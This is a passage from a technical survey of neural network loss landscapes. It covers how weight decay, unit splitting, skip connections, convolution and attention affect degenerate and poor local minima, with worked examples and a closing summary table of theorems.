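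The theorem also doesn't say whether the minima are good, and unequal penalties can create poor ones. Take the deep linear example with two inputs, one hidden unit, two outputs, $X$ the identity and $Y=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. Let the output weights be $(s,a)$ and the input weights $(t,b)$. With a coefficient of $0.05$ on every weight, the critical point at $s=t=0$ and $a=b=\sqrt{0.95}$ is a saddle. Raising the coefficient of $s$ alone to 5 doesn't move this point, but the part of the Hessian that belongs to $s$ and $t$ becomes

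$$\begin{pmatrix}5.95&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is positive definite. The other two eigenvalues are $1.9$ and $0.1$. The saddle has become a non-degenerate local minimum with loss 2.05, although $R=\mathrm{diag}(1.5,\,0)$ achieves a loss of 1.375.

Mehta and colleagues found poor minima by solving the gradient equations. For a linear network these equations are polynomials, and a numerical method can find all their complex solutions when the network is small. In one instance with three inputs, two hidden units, three outputs and random coefficients between 0 and 1, they found minima with losses of 7.137 and 7.168. Each came in four versions that differ only in the signs of the weights into and out of the hidden units. For a network with eight weights, the general upper bound is $3^8=6{,}561$ critical points. The equations typically had 225 complex solutions, and at most 29 were real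 in any of 1,000 random instances.

### Ordinary weight decay keeps rotations

Ordinary weight decay uses the same coefficient for every weight. To see what this leaves flat, take one input, two linear hidden units and one output. Write $w$ for the two incoming weights and $v$ for the two outgoing ones. With input 1 and target 1 the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-v\cdot w)^2+\tfrac\lambda2\big(\|v\|^2+\|w\|^2\big),\qquad 0<\lambda<1 .$$

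The nonzero critical points are those with $v=w$ and $\|v\|^2=1-\lambda$, which form a circle of global minima. Rotating $v$ and $w$ by the same angle changes neither $v\cdot w$ nor the penalty. At every point of the circle, the Hessian has eigenvalues $2-2\lambda$, $2\lambda$, $2\lambda$ and $0$. The network with one hidden unit has only two isolated minima because no continuous rotation exists in one dimension.

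Now let the coefficient be $\lambda_1$ for the first unit's weights and a larger $\lambda_2$ for the second unit's. Only four points of the circle remain critical points, and they shift slightly. Two of them use only the first unit and are global minima, where the smallest curvature involving the unused unit is $\lambda_2-\lambda_1$. The other two use only the second unit and are strict saddles. With $\lambda_1=0.10$ and $\lambda_2=0.11$, the smallest eigenvalue at the minima is $0.01$, so the Hessian is positive definite but close to singular. Each of the four points has two zero weights, so only the theorem of Bottman and colleagues applies to them.

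Giving each layer its own regularization coefficient is not enough to make the Hessian positive definite, because rotating a hidden layer preserves the norm of each weight matrix. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive a formula for all critical points of deep linear networks with one coefficient per layer, and the formula still contains arbitrary rotations between the layers. Bottman and colleagues prove that if every hidden layer of a linear network has at least two units and is at least as wide as the input and the output, the global minima under ordinary weight decay with a small enough coefficient are never isolated. They assume only that the best linear fit isn't constant.

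Weight decay still removes most of the flat directions. Without it, the two $2\times2$ layers trained to reproduce their input have eight directions, four of them flat. With it, the minima are $W_1=\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,Q$ and $W_2=\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,Q^{\top}$ for any orthogonal matrix $Q$. Three of the four zero eigenvalues rise to $2\lambda$, and the fourth stays at zero because rotating $Q$ doesn't change the loss.

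Nonlinear activations usually break rotational symmetry. If tanh replaces the linear activation in the network with two hidden units and $\lambda=0.1$, there is a minimum at which each unit contributes half the output, with incoming weights of about $0.658$ and outgoing weights of about $0.754$. The Hessian there has eigenvalues of about $0.04$, $0.23$, $0.23$ and $1.22$, so it is positive definite even though the network has four weights and only one training example. Bottman and colleagues conjecture that weight decay makes the loss a Morse function for feedforward networks with nonlinear activations and enough data. They prove a similar result for a broad class of smooth functions, but their condition allows at most one zero Hessian eigenvalue at any critical point of the unregularized function, and typical networks have many more.

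They also have a negative result about a penalty that multiplies the squared norms of the weight matrices instead of adding them. For two weights, the penalized loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-vw)^2+\epsilon\,v^2w^2 ,$$

which depends only on the product $vw$. The minima move from the curve $vw=1$ to the curve $vw=1/(1+2\epsilon)$ and remain degenerate. Bottman and colleagues show that networks with at least two hidden layers also have a continuum of critical points where the Hessian of the loss vanishes entirely. This happens for linear and nonlinear activations alike, because the penalty and its first two derivatives are zero wherever two of the matrices are zero.

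### Splitting a ReLU unit

ReLU networks have no general rotational symmetry, but weight decay still leaves them a way to move. Take a unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, and a spare unit whose weights are all zero. Replace them with two units that have the weights

$$(\sqrt t\,w,\ \sqrt t\,v)\quad\text{and}\quad(\sqrt{1-t}\,w,\ \sqrt{1-t}\,v),\qquad 0\le t\le1 .$$

The first unit contributes $t\,v\max(0,w\cdot x)$ to the output and the second contributes $(1-t)\,v\max(0,w\cdot x)$, so their sum is the same as before. The sum of the squared weights doesn't change either, since $t+(1-t)=1$. A minimum with a spare unit and at least one active unit therefore lies on a curve of equally good points. If the two hidden units in the circle example are ReLUs, the curve is the quarter of the circle on which both incoming weights are nonnegative.

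The same construction gives a counterexample to the conjecture of Bottman and colleagues. The activation is now a ReLU with a smoothed corner, equal to 0 for inputs below 0 and to its input above 1. The training inputs are 10 and 20, with targets 10 and 20, so two hidden units with incoming weights above $0.1$ act as the identity on both examples. With $\lambda=1$, the points with $v=w$, $\|v\|^2=0.998$ and both weights above $0.1$ form an arc of minima. Adding more examples on the same line doesn't remove the arc. The conjecture can therefore hold only for activations without sloping straight segments, such as tanh or the sigmoid.

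A similar argument applies to a wide ReLU network even if no unit is spare. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, one output and $N$ training examples. At a local minimum, each unit's incoming weights $w_i$ and outgoing weight $v_i$ have the same norm, since otherwise rescaling the unit would lower the penalty. The total penalty is then $\lambda\sum_ip_i$, where $p_i=|v_i|\,\|w_i\|$. Unit $i$ contributes the vector $p_ig_i$ to the outputs on the $N$ examples, where $g_i$ depends only on the direction of $w_i$ and the sign of $v_i$.

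If more than $N$ units are active, the vectors $g_i$ are linearly dependent, so $\sum_ic_ig_i=0$ for some numbers $c_i$ that aren't all zero. Changing each $p_i$ to $p_i+\tau c_i$ leaves every prediction unchanged and changes the penalty by $\lambda\tau\sum_ic_i$. At a local minimum $\sum_ic_i$ must be zero, because otherwise a small $\tau$ of the right sign would lower the loss. The minimum therefore lies on a curve of minima with the same loss. If at most $N$ units are active in a network with more than $N$ units, at least one unit is inactive, so an active unit can be split into two.

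Once a network of this kind has more hidden units than training examples, weight decay can't make the Hessian positive definite at any local minimum except possibly the zero network. Venturi and colleagues proved that the unregularized loss has no spurious valleys once the network reaches roughly the same width.

The variables $p_i$ are a step towards a convex description of the whole problem. Kamber and Parhi credit Pilanci and Ergen (2020) with showing that training a ReLU network can be equivalent to a convex problem. For one hidden layer with enough units, replace each unit by the vector $u=|v|\,w$, whose length is $p$. Two units with the same activation pattern and the same sign of $v$ can merge by adding their vectors. This preserves the output and doesn't raise the penalty, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. We therefore need at most one vector $u_j$ with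 positive sign and one vector $u_j'$ with negative sign for each pattern $j$. With $X$ holding the inputs as columns, $y$ the vector of targets and $D_j$ the diagonal matrix that marks the active examples, the problem is to minimize

$$\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_jD_jX^{\top}(u_j-u_j')-y\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\big(\|u_j\|+\|u_j'\|\big),$$

where each vector has to produce its own pattern. This is convex, at the price of one pair of vectors for every possible pattern.

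Because the squared error is strictly convex in the predictions, all global minima make the same predictions on the training data and so leave the same errors $e_i$. The dual of the convex problem, a second optimization problem whose variables are multipliers on the examples, determines which units can appear. For every direction $u$ of length one,

$$\Big|\sum_ie_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i)\Big|\le\lambda ,$$

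with equality for the directions that active units use. Any unit that violated the inequality would reduce the squared error by more than it costs in penalty. If only finitely many directions reach equality and their output vectors are linearly independent, the global minima differ only in how the network splits its units.

According to Kamber and Parhi, Kim and co-authors used this duality in 2024 to characterize the set of solutions for networks with one hidden layer, and found a phase transition in which the structure of this set changes abruptly as the width increases. A change of this kind occurs even in the smallest case, with one example, where the global minimum is a single point for one ReLU unit and the global minima form an arc for two. Kamber and Parhi also report that Boursier and co-authors extended the results on activation patterns to weight decay in 2025. With enough units,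 almost all patterns have no poor minima, but this helps training only if the initial weights are large.

### Deep matrix factorization with weight decay

For deep linear networks with weight decay, the description of the critical points is now nearly complete, at least when $X$ is the identity. Training then amounts to factorizing the target matrix $Y$. Chen and colleagues start from the gradient equations, which imply for equal coefficients that

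$$W_kW_k^{\top}=W_{k+1}^{\top}W_{k+1}$$

for neighbouring layers. All the matrices then have the same nonzero singular values, and the problem separates into chains of single weights, one for each singular value of $Y$. With three layers, a chain for the singular value $y$ has either $w=0$ or a positive solution of $w(y-w^3)=\lambda$. For small $\lambda$ there are two positive solutions.

They require no condition on $Y$ or the widths. With one hidden layer, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle, as earlier authors had shown. With more hidden layers poor local minima appear. For $Y=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, three layers, hidden widths of at least two and $\lambda=0.1$, the critical points that use only the larger positive solutions are:

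| Product $R$ | Regularized loss | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 2.50 | Poor local minimum |
| $\mathrm{diag}(0,\,0.90)$ | 2.14 | Strict saddle |
| $\mathrm{diag}(1.92,\,0)$ | 0.73 | Poor local minimum |
| $\mathrm{diag}(1.92,\,0.90)$ | 0.38 | Global minimum |

Any critical point that uses a smaller positive solution is a strict saddle. The second row is a saddle because, as without weight decay, the network can rotate the direction it uses toward the larger singular value. In the third row, it already uses the larger one. Learning the other singular value would require increasing weights in all three layers from zero, and for small weights the penalty outweighs the gain.

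Degenerate saddles occur only at exceptional values of $\lambda$, where the two positive solutions merge. For $y=1$ and three layers, this happens at $\lambda\approx0.472$. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for all other values of $\lambda$, gradient descent from random weights almost always reaches a local minimum.

Kamber and Parhi studied the global minima when no hidden layer is a bottleneck. For almost every $Y$, all of them have the same product $R$, and each layer has the same norm at all of them. The exceptions are targets with a singular value for which zero and a nonzero solution are equally good. In the example with $Y=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the global minimum uses both singular values for $\lambda$ below about $0.397$, only the larger one from there to $\lambda=1$, and neither above that. The function is therefore unique, but the weights can still be changed by rotations between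 layers.

Convergence proofs don't need a positive definite Hessian if the loss curves upward in the directions leading away from the set of minima. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) establishes a condition of this kind, called an error bound. Near the set of critical points, the distance to the set is at most a constant times the length of the gradient. According to Chen and colleagues, the bound requires a mild condition on the widths and excludes exceptional values of $\lambda$, and it can be used to prove that gradient descent converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. In experiments, gradient descent also converged linearly with ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh activations, but the theory for nonlinear networks is still open.

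### Fixing some of the weights

One can also hold a redundant weight constant instead of penalizing it. In *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) assume that a teacher network with $k$ hidden units generates noiseless targets from normally distributed inputs. The student has the same number of hidden units, the teacher's incoming weight vectors are linearly independent (so $k$ can't exceed the input dimension), and the output weights are known and fixed. With enough examples, the Hessian is then positive definite with high probability near the teacher's weights.

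At the teacher's weights all errors vanish, so a flat direction can't change any output to first order. Suppose the incoming weights $w_i$ move in the directions $u_i$. For a ReLU network, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i\,:\,w_i\cdot x>0}v_i\,u_i\cdot x=0\quad\text{for all } x .$$

Crossing the plane $w_i\cdot x=0$ switches only unit $i$, so $u_i\cdot x$ must be zero on that plane and $u_i$ must be a multiple $c_iw_i$. The sum becomes $\sum_ic_iv_i\max(0,w_i\cdot x)$, and its terms can't cancel because each has its kink on a different plane. Every $c_i$ is therefore zero, and there is no flat direction. In a linear network all units are always on, and the condition is $\sum_iv_iu_i=0$. With $d$ inputs, this leaves $d(k-1)$ flat directions even though the output weights are fixed.

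The theorem covers ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. As *Fast, Distribution-free Predictive Inference for Neural Networks with Coverage Guarantees* (2023) restates it, the neighbourhood shrinks polynomially as the number of units grows, and the number of examples needed is proportional to the input dimension, apart from further polynomial factors. Gradient descent has to start inside this neighbourhood, so Zhong and colleagues first estimate the weights with a tensor method, which uses averages of products of the data. Their complete guarantee requires a smooth activation that scales with its input, such as the squared ReLU, so it doesn't cover the ReLU. *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy* (2018) proves a similar local result for classification.

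Rescaling can be ruled out without fixing a whole layer. *Nonlinear Inductive Matrix Completion based on One-layer Neural Networks* (Zhong, Jain and colleagues, 2018) analyses a recommender system that predicts a rating as the inner product of the outputs of two one-layer networks, one for the user and one for the item. With sigmoid or tanh activations, the Hessian near the true weights is positive definite without fixing any weights. With ReLUs, multiplying one user unit's weights by a positive number and dividing the matching item unit's weights by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. Fixing one weight for each pair of units removes this freedom, and the Hessian is then positive definite with high probability. With linear activations and $k$ units in each network, one network's weights can be multiplied by any invertible $k\times k$ matrix if the other's are multiplied by its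 inverse transpose, so one would have to fix $k^2$ weights instead of $k$.

The lower bound on the eigenvalues is proportional to the square of the smallest fixed weight. In the two-weight loss $\frac12(1-vw)^2$, the second derivative with respect to $w$ is $v^2$. Fixing $v$ at $0.01$ therefore makes the minimum non-degenerate, but the second derivative is only $0.0001$.

These results depend on the student having no spare units. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) returns to the ReLU teacher with perpendicular weight vectors of length one and output weights fixed at 1. If student and teacher both have $k$ units, the global minima are $k!$ isolated points, one for each order of the units. At each of them every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least $\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.091$ (for a loss without the factor $\frac12$).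 If the student has even one more unit, the global minima form a continuum, since two units with weights $\alpha v_1$ and $(1-\alpha)v_1$ together compute the same function as a teacher unit with weights $v_1$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Weight decay would break this particular tie because the output weights are fixed, which makes the penalty on the two units proportional to $\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2$, and this is smallest at $\alpha=\frac12$.

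Safran and colleagues also prove that without weight decay the wider student's loss isn't convex near its global minima. Every neighbourhood of a minimum where the loss is differentiable contains points where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Suppose the teacher has one unit $v$ and the student has two equal units $\frac12s$, where $s$ is $v$ rotated by a small angle. On the plane $s\cdot x=0$ the student outputs 0, while the teacher's output is positive on half of the plane. Turning the student units apart, to $\frac12s+\delta z$ and $\frac12s-\delta z$, raises the student's output only near this plane, where it is too low on average, so the loss falls in proportion to $\delta^2$. When $s=v$, the student's output on the plane is already correct and this effect disappears, so the negative curvature occurs near the minimum but not at it.

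The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also fails near these minima. This doesn't contradict the positive results for overparameterized networks, because those results concern finite training sets, while Safran and colleagues average the loss over all inputs. However, they show that in most directions around a global minimum, the gradient still leads back toward it.

Safran and colleagues prove that the same splitting, which replaces one unit with two parallel ones, turns a poor minimum of the narrower network into a saddle with a downhill direction. The proof assumes a condition on the lengths of the weight vectors, which they checked in experiments. Splitting a unit therefore removes the positive definite Hessian that made Safran and Shamir's six-unit minimum a trap.

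## Residual, convolutional and transformer networks

The networks so far are fully connected, with each layer receiving only the output of the layer before it. Most networks in use have more structure. Residual networks (ResNets) add the input of each block of layers to its output, convolutional networks apply the same few weights at many positions, and transformers compute some of their weights from the input. Some landscape theorems extend to these architectures, but they often prove something weaker than that every local minimum is global.

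### Linear residual networks

Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, studied the deep linear network

$$\hat y=(I+A_n)\cdots(I+A_1)\,x ,$$

in which a layer with zero weights passes its input on unchanged. The targets are $y=Rx$ plus Gaussian noise, and the squared loss is averaged over the whole distribution. If every $A_k$ shortens every vector (its norm is below 1), every critical point is a global minimum.

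The proof takes a few lines. Let $E=(I+A_n)\cdots(I+A_1)-R$ be the error and $S$ the average of $xx^{\top}$, which must be invertible. The gradient with respect to $A_k$ is

$$2\,(I+A_{k+1})^{\top}\cdots(I+A_n)^{\top}\,E\,S\,(I+A_1)^{\top}\cdots(I+A_{k-1})^{\top}.$$

A matrix of norm below 1 can't cancel the identity, so all the factors around $E$ are invertible, and the gradient is zero only if $E=0$. If the norms are at most $\tau<1$ and $s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, the same calculation gives a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

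$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ge 4n(1-\tau)^{2n-2}\,s\,(L-L_{\min}).$$

Hardt and Ma also prove that deep enough networks have a global minimum in this region if $R$ has a positive determinant. If the singular values of $R$ lie between $\frac12$ and $2$, their bound on the norms is about $14.65/n$, so 15 layers suffice. But with $\tau=14.65/n$, the factor $(1-\tau)^{2n-2}$ is at most about $2\times10^{-13}$, so the inequality gives no useful rate of convergence. Hardt and Ma didn't try to optimize the constants.

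The restriction to small $A_k$ is needed because adding the identity only moves the origin of the loss surface. With two layers of one unit and target 1, the loss is $\frac12(1-(1+a)(1+b))^2$, which is the two-weight loss $\frac12(1-vw)^2$ shifted by one unit in each coordinate. Its saddle is at $a=b=-1$, on the edge of the region, and its minima still form a hyperbola. *Learning the identity* (2026) calls the corresponding set for wider layers the "identity manifold". Residual connections therefore don't make the minima of a linear network less degenerate.

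Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017), in *Global Optimality Conditions for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the result from a more general test. In a deep linear network without a bottleneck, and under full-rank conditions on the data, a critical point is a global minimum if the product of all the weight matrices has full rank, and a saddle otherwise. They also drop the assumption that $R$ has a positive determinant, but this gains little. If the determinant of $R$ is negative, the region contains no critical points, because every $I+A_k$ there has a positive determinant and no product of them can equal $R$. In the two-weight case with target $-1$, gradient descent from $a=b=0$ converges to the saddle at $a=b=-1$.

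### One nonlinear residual block

For nonlinear networks, Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, compares local minima with the best linear fit instead of the global minimum. The network has one output,

$$p(x)=w^{\top}\big(x+Vf(x)\big),$$

where $f$ can be a network of any depth with its own weights. The loss must be convex and twice differentiable in the output and satisfy mild smoothness conditions. Shamir proves that no local minimum is worse than the best linear predictor.

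Kawaguchi and Bengio (2018), in *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets*, extend this to several outputs and any convex differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, provided that the number of outputs exceeds neither the number of inputs nor the number of features $f$. They also show that the loss at a local minimum equals the lowest loss that any linear combination of the inputs and the current features can reach. "Bad" in their title therefore means worse than a linear model, so a local minimum that isn't bad in this sense can still be worse than the global minimum.

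For one output, a short argument gives both results. Compare the network with any predictor $r_1^{\top}x+r_2^{\top}f(x)$ that uses the same features. If $w\ne0$, move $w$ in the direction $r_1-w$ and $V$ in the direction $w(r_2-V^{\top}r_1)^{\top}/\|w\|^2$. To first order, the output changes by

$$r_1^{\top}x+r_2^{\top}f(x)-p(x),$$

so every prediction heads straight for that of the comparison predictor. Since the loss is convex in the predictions, it falls at once if the comparison predictor is better. If $w=0$, changing $V$ alone has no effect, so its curvature is zero. At a minimum, the mixed second derivatives with $w$ must then vanish too, and together with the zero gradient this implies that no combination of inputs and features improves on predicting zero.

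With $w=-1$, $v=-2$, $u=1$ and $b=c=0$, the block $w(x+v\max(0,ux+b))+c$ computes $|x|$ and fits the points $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ exactly. With $w=1$, $v=-1$, $u=1$, $b=2$ and $c=\frac83$, the unit is on for all three inputs and the output is $\frac23$ at each. Small changes to the weights leave the unit on, so the three outputs stay on a straight line, and this is the same poor minimum as in the plain ReLU network.

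The skip connection does help when units are off. For the targets 1, 0 and 2 at the same inputs, a plain ReLU network with all units off is stuck at the constant output 1, with a summed squared error of 2. The residual network still receives $x$ directly, so the error at its local minima is at most 1.5, the error of the best-fitting line.

These theorems concern exact local minima. Shamir warns that the weights might diverge during training, and that far from the origin an almost critical point can be much worse than a linear predictor.

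### Several residual blocks

One can't apply the single-block theorem to each block in turn, because a block can make the best linear fit worse, even at a global minimum. *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) gives an example with inputs 1, 2.5 and 3 and targets 1, 3 and 2. The best linear fit to the raw inputs has a mean squared error of 0.32. At one global minimum of a two-block network, the best linear fit to the first block's output has an error of 0.38, and the second block then reduces the error to zero.

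They nevertheless prove that, for any number of blocks, a critical point where the loss is twice differentiable either has a loss no higher than the best linear predictor's or has a Hessian with a negative eigenvalue, provided two conditions hold at that point. The outputs of the last block must vary in every direction over the data, and the matrices applied to the inputs of the nonlinear parts of the later blocks must all map at least one common direction to zero. The second condition always holds if these matrices have fewer rows in total than the network has inputs. With 784 inputs and ten blocks, that allows an average of 87 rows for each of the nine later blocks.

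Yun and colleagues also give six data points on which every local minimum of a plain network with one ReLU unit has an error at least as large as the best-fitting line's, while a residual network does better than the line. For one version of their data, the line has an error of $0.533$, and they give weights for the residual network with an error of $0.518$. The comparison favours the residual network because its output can slope on both sides of its kink, while the plain network's output is constant on one side.

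### A skip connection that removes poor minima

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, prove zero loss at local minima rather than a comparison with a linear model, but for a much narrower class of problems. A student network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases is trained to match a teacher of the same kind, with the loss averaged over normally distributed inputs. The teacher's output weights are positive and its incoming weight vectors lie in a plane. Both networks also have a linear term $b^{\top}x$, which the student learns. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with nonnegative output weights has zero loss. Computer-checked proofs accompany the paper.

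The proof starts from the identity $\max(0,z)=\frac12|z|+\frac12z$. The first part is an even function and the second is odd, so for normally distributed inputs they contribute separately to the loss. Let $M$ be the sum of the student's incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, and $M_*$ the same sum for the teacher. Then

$$L_{\text{plain}}=L_{\text{even}}+\tfrac18\|M-M_*\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{skip}}=L_{\text{even}}+\tfrac12\|b-b_*\|^2 ,$$

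where $L_{\text{even}}$ is the loss with activation $\frac12|z|$, and $b_*$ is the best linear term for the current hidden weights. In the plain network, a change that lowers $L_{\text{even}}$ can raise the other term. With a skip, $b$ can follow $b_*$ and keep that term at zero.

Width alone doesn't have this effect. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a plain teacher with two inputs and three equal units at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. Every student with three or more units has a poor local minimum. In the wider students, several units share one direction at this minimum, and splitting a unit this way doesn't create a path along which the loss decreases. This is consistent with the finding that extra units help when the teacher's weight vectors are all perpendicular to each other, because this teacher's are not.

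The positive result is also consistent with the poor minimum of the residual block on three points. That minimum requires a bias that keeps a unit active for all the data, whereas a unit without a bias is active for exactly half of all normally distributed inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result holds even if the teacher's weight vectors don't lie in a plane. For finite data, their theorem covers only minima that remain lowest within a ball of fixed radius, and the sample accuracy it requires depends on that radius.

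### Linear convolutional networks

Convolution can create poor minima even without an activation function. In one dimension, a convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along its input. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Merkh and colleagues, 2021) treats composing two such layers as multiplying polynomials. The filters $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ combine into the filter $(ac,\,ad+bc,\,bd)$, whose entries are the coefficients of $(ax+b)(cx+d)$. The network can therefore represent only filters whose quadratics have real roots.

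Let the target filter be $(1,0,0.9)$, which has no real roots, and measure the squared error on the coefficients:

$$L=(ac-1)^2+(ad+bc)^2+(bd-0.9)^2 .$$

At $a=c=0$ and $b=d=\sqrt{0.9}$ the loss is 1. Changing $a$ and $c$ slightly adds $0.9(a^2+c^2)-0.2\,ac$ to second order, which is positive, so the point is a local minimum. It is not a global minimum, because $a=c=1$ and $b=d=0$ gives a loss of $0.81$. The squared loss of a fully connected linear network has no local minima that are not global.

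Here the trap lies in the set of functions the network can represent. Kohn and colleagues also found a poor minimum when the network can represent every filter of the right length. They used filters of sizes 2 and 3, whose product can be any cubic, and the target $(x+y)(x^2+\frac1{10}y^2)$. With the first weight of the shorter filter fixed at 1 to rule out rescaling, there is a local minimum near

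$$(x+0.058y)(x^2+0.942xy+0.051y^2),$$

with a positive definite Hessian and a loss of about $0.0094$, although zero is attainable. Both factors vanish at $x=-0.058$, $y=1$. To first order, changing the filters can't alter the value of their product there, but the target's value is about $0.097$.

Trager and colleagues showed that the parametrization alone can't create a local minimum in a fully connected linear network, because one can move the weights without changing the function until the gradient is no longer zero. A linear convolutional network has too few symmetries for this. Apart from rescaling, only finitely many sets of filters produce a given nonzero product, so there are fewer flat directions along which to escape.

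The stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step, is 1 in the examples above. Kohn, Montúfar and colleagues prove in *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2023) that if every stride before the last layer is larger than 1, then for almost all sufficiently large data sets no critical point of the squared loss with a nonzero product comes from the parametrization alone. This excludes traps like the one in the cubic example, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining minima are good, because the set of functions the network can represent is still curved.

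### Very wide convolutional networks

In *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, Nguyen and Hein (2017) extend their theorem on wide fully connected networks to nonlinear convolutional networks. The layer with at least as many units as training examples can now be convolutional, but the next layer must be fully connected. As before, if the activations are analytic, all critical points outside a set of zero volume have zero loss.

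A convolutional layer can be wide without having many weights. On the MNIST digits, 89 filters of $3\times3$ weights produce $26\times26\times89=60{,}164$ units, which meets the requirement of at least one unit for each of the 60,000 training images. Nguyen and Hein found that such a network classified all the training images correctly with 30 filters, so in practice a network can fit the training set with fewer units than the theory requires.

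They report that the first layer of VGG, an image classifier, has about 3 million units, more than the 1.2 million images in ImageNet. But the theorem on critical points doesn't cover VGG, because another convolutional layer follows the wide one. The gradient for each shared weight in that later layer is a sum of many gradients, and the sum can be zero even when the separate gradients aren't. VGG also uses ReLUs and max pooling, which the theorem excludes.

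Nguyen and Hein conjecture, as they did for fully connected networks, that the exceptional weights contain no poor minima. Their definition includes fully connected networks, so the sigmoid counterexample with three hidden units also refutes this conjecture. The example first has to be turned into the classification task they assume, by adding a second output with targets 0, 1 and 0 and negative output weights.

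### Attention

In a transformer, attention layers let each token draw on the others. If the rows of $X$ are the token vectors, one attention layer computes

$$F(X)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_K}}\Big)\,XW_V .$$

The softmax makes every entry positive and each row sum to 1, so each output is a weighted average of the rows of $XW_V$. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the exact Hessian of this single layer under the squared loss. The result describes the shape of the loss surface but does not establish how good its minima are.

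The Hessian with respect to the value weights $W_V$ has the same structure as in an ordinary layer. The output is linear in $W_V$, so the loss is convex in $W_V$ when the other weights stay fixed. The loss is not convex in the query weights $W_Q$, because the softmax adds a second-derivative term that can be negative. Therefore, the proof that linear and ReLU networks have a nonnegative Hessian trace wherever the Hessian exists doesn't apply to softmax attention.

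If the attention weights are held constant, the first sum in the Hessian grows with the square of the token vectors' magnitude in the value block and with its sixth power in the query block. In a one-block GPT-2 model at initialization, Ormaniec and colleagues found much smaller entries in the Hessian's query block than in its value block.

The formula also implies that minima are degenerate. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QM$ and $W_K$ by $W_KM^{-\top}$ leaves $W_QW_K^{\top}$ unchanged. If $d_K=64$ and $W_Q$ has full column rank, this gives at least 4,096 flat directions at every critical point. With ordinary weight decay, the loss is still unchanged when $M$ is a rotation, and these rotations form a 2,016-dimensional family.

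Softmax attention can also have poor minima. Suppose each sequence has two tokens with values 0 and 1. The query weight $w_Q$ multiplies a constant, and the key weight $w_K$ multiplies a separate coordinate that is 0 for the first token and $k$ for the second. The output is then $\sigma(k\,w_Qw_K)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Two sequences, one with $k=10$ and target $0.55$ and the other with $k=0.7$ and target $0.25$, give the single-unit error function of Auer and co-authors, with $w=w_Qw_K$. If the value weights are fixed, the poor minimum at $w\approx-1.57$ becomes a curve of poor minima, $w_Qw_K\approx-1.57$.

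Removing the softmax, as in linear attention, doesn't fix this. With a constant query and a single token $x$ with two entries, a linear attention layer outputs $(p\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$, where $p$ combines the query and key weights and $v$ holds the value weights. The coefficients are $p_1v_1$, $p_1v_2+p_2v_1$ and $p_2v_2$, just as for two convolutional filters of size 2. For the training tokens $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ with targets $x_1^2+0.9x_2^2$, the loss has a local minimum where the output is about $1.57x_2^2$ and the summed squared error is $1.67$. The output $1.6x_1^2$ has a lower error of $1.35$.

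### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts a trained model by freezing a weight matrix $W_0$ and learning a correction $BA$ of small rank. If the model is a single linear layer with the squared loss, then

$$\tfrac12\|(W_0+BA)X-Y\|^2=\tfrac12\|BAX-(Y-W_0X)\|^2 ,$$

which is the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer and targets $Y-W_0X$. It therefore has no poor local minima, whatever the data and the rank.

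One can linearize the training of a nonlinear model by replacing its output with the first-order approximation around the frozen weights. The output on each training example then depends on a different weighted sum of the entries of $BA$, so the result for linear networks no longer applies. The example of approximating $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ by a rank-one matrix, with errors on the zero entries counted three times, has this form and has a poor local minimum. If the rank of $BA$ is unrestricted, the theorem of Laurent and von Brecht applies again, so every local minimum of the linearized problem is global.

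### What the theorems cover

| Architecture | Theorem | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear residual | Hardt and Ma | Squared loss, all $A_k$ of norm below 1 | Critical points are global minima |
| One residual block | Shamir | One output, smooth convex loss | Local minima no worse than linear |
| One residual block | Kawaguchi and Bengio | Convex differentiable loss, few outputs | Local minima optimal for the current features |
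| Several residual blocks | Yun and colleagues | Smooth convex loss, two rank conditions | Critical points no worse than linear, or strict saddles |
| One ReLU layer with linear skip | Zimmermann and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, positive planar teacher | Local minima with nonnegative output weights have zero loss |
| Linear convolutional, strides above 1 | Kohn and colleagues | Squared loss, almost all large data sets | No nonzero critical points from the parametrization alone |
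| Wide convolutional | Nguyen and Hein | Squared loss, fully connected layer after the wide one | Critical points outside a set of zero volume have zero loss |
| One softmax attention layer | Ormaniec and colleagues | Squared loss | Exact Hessian, no guarantee of quality |

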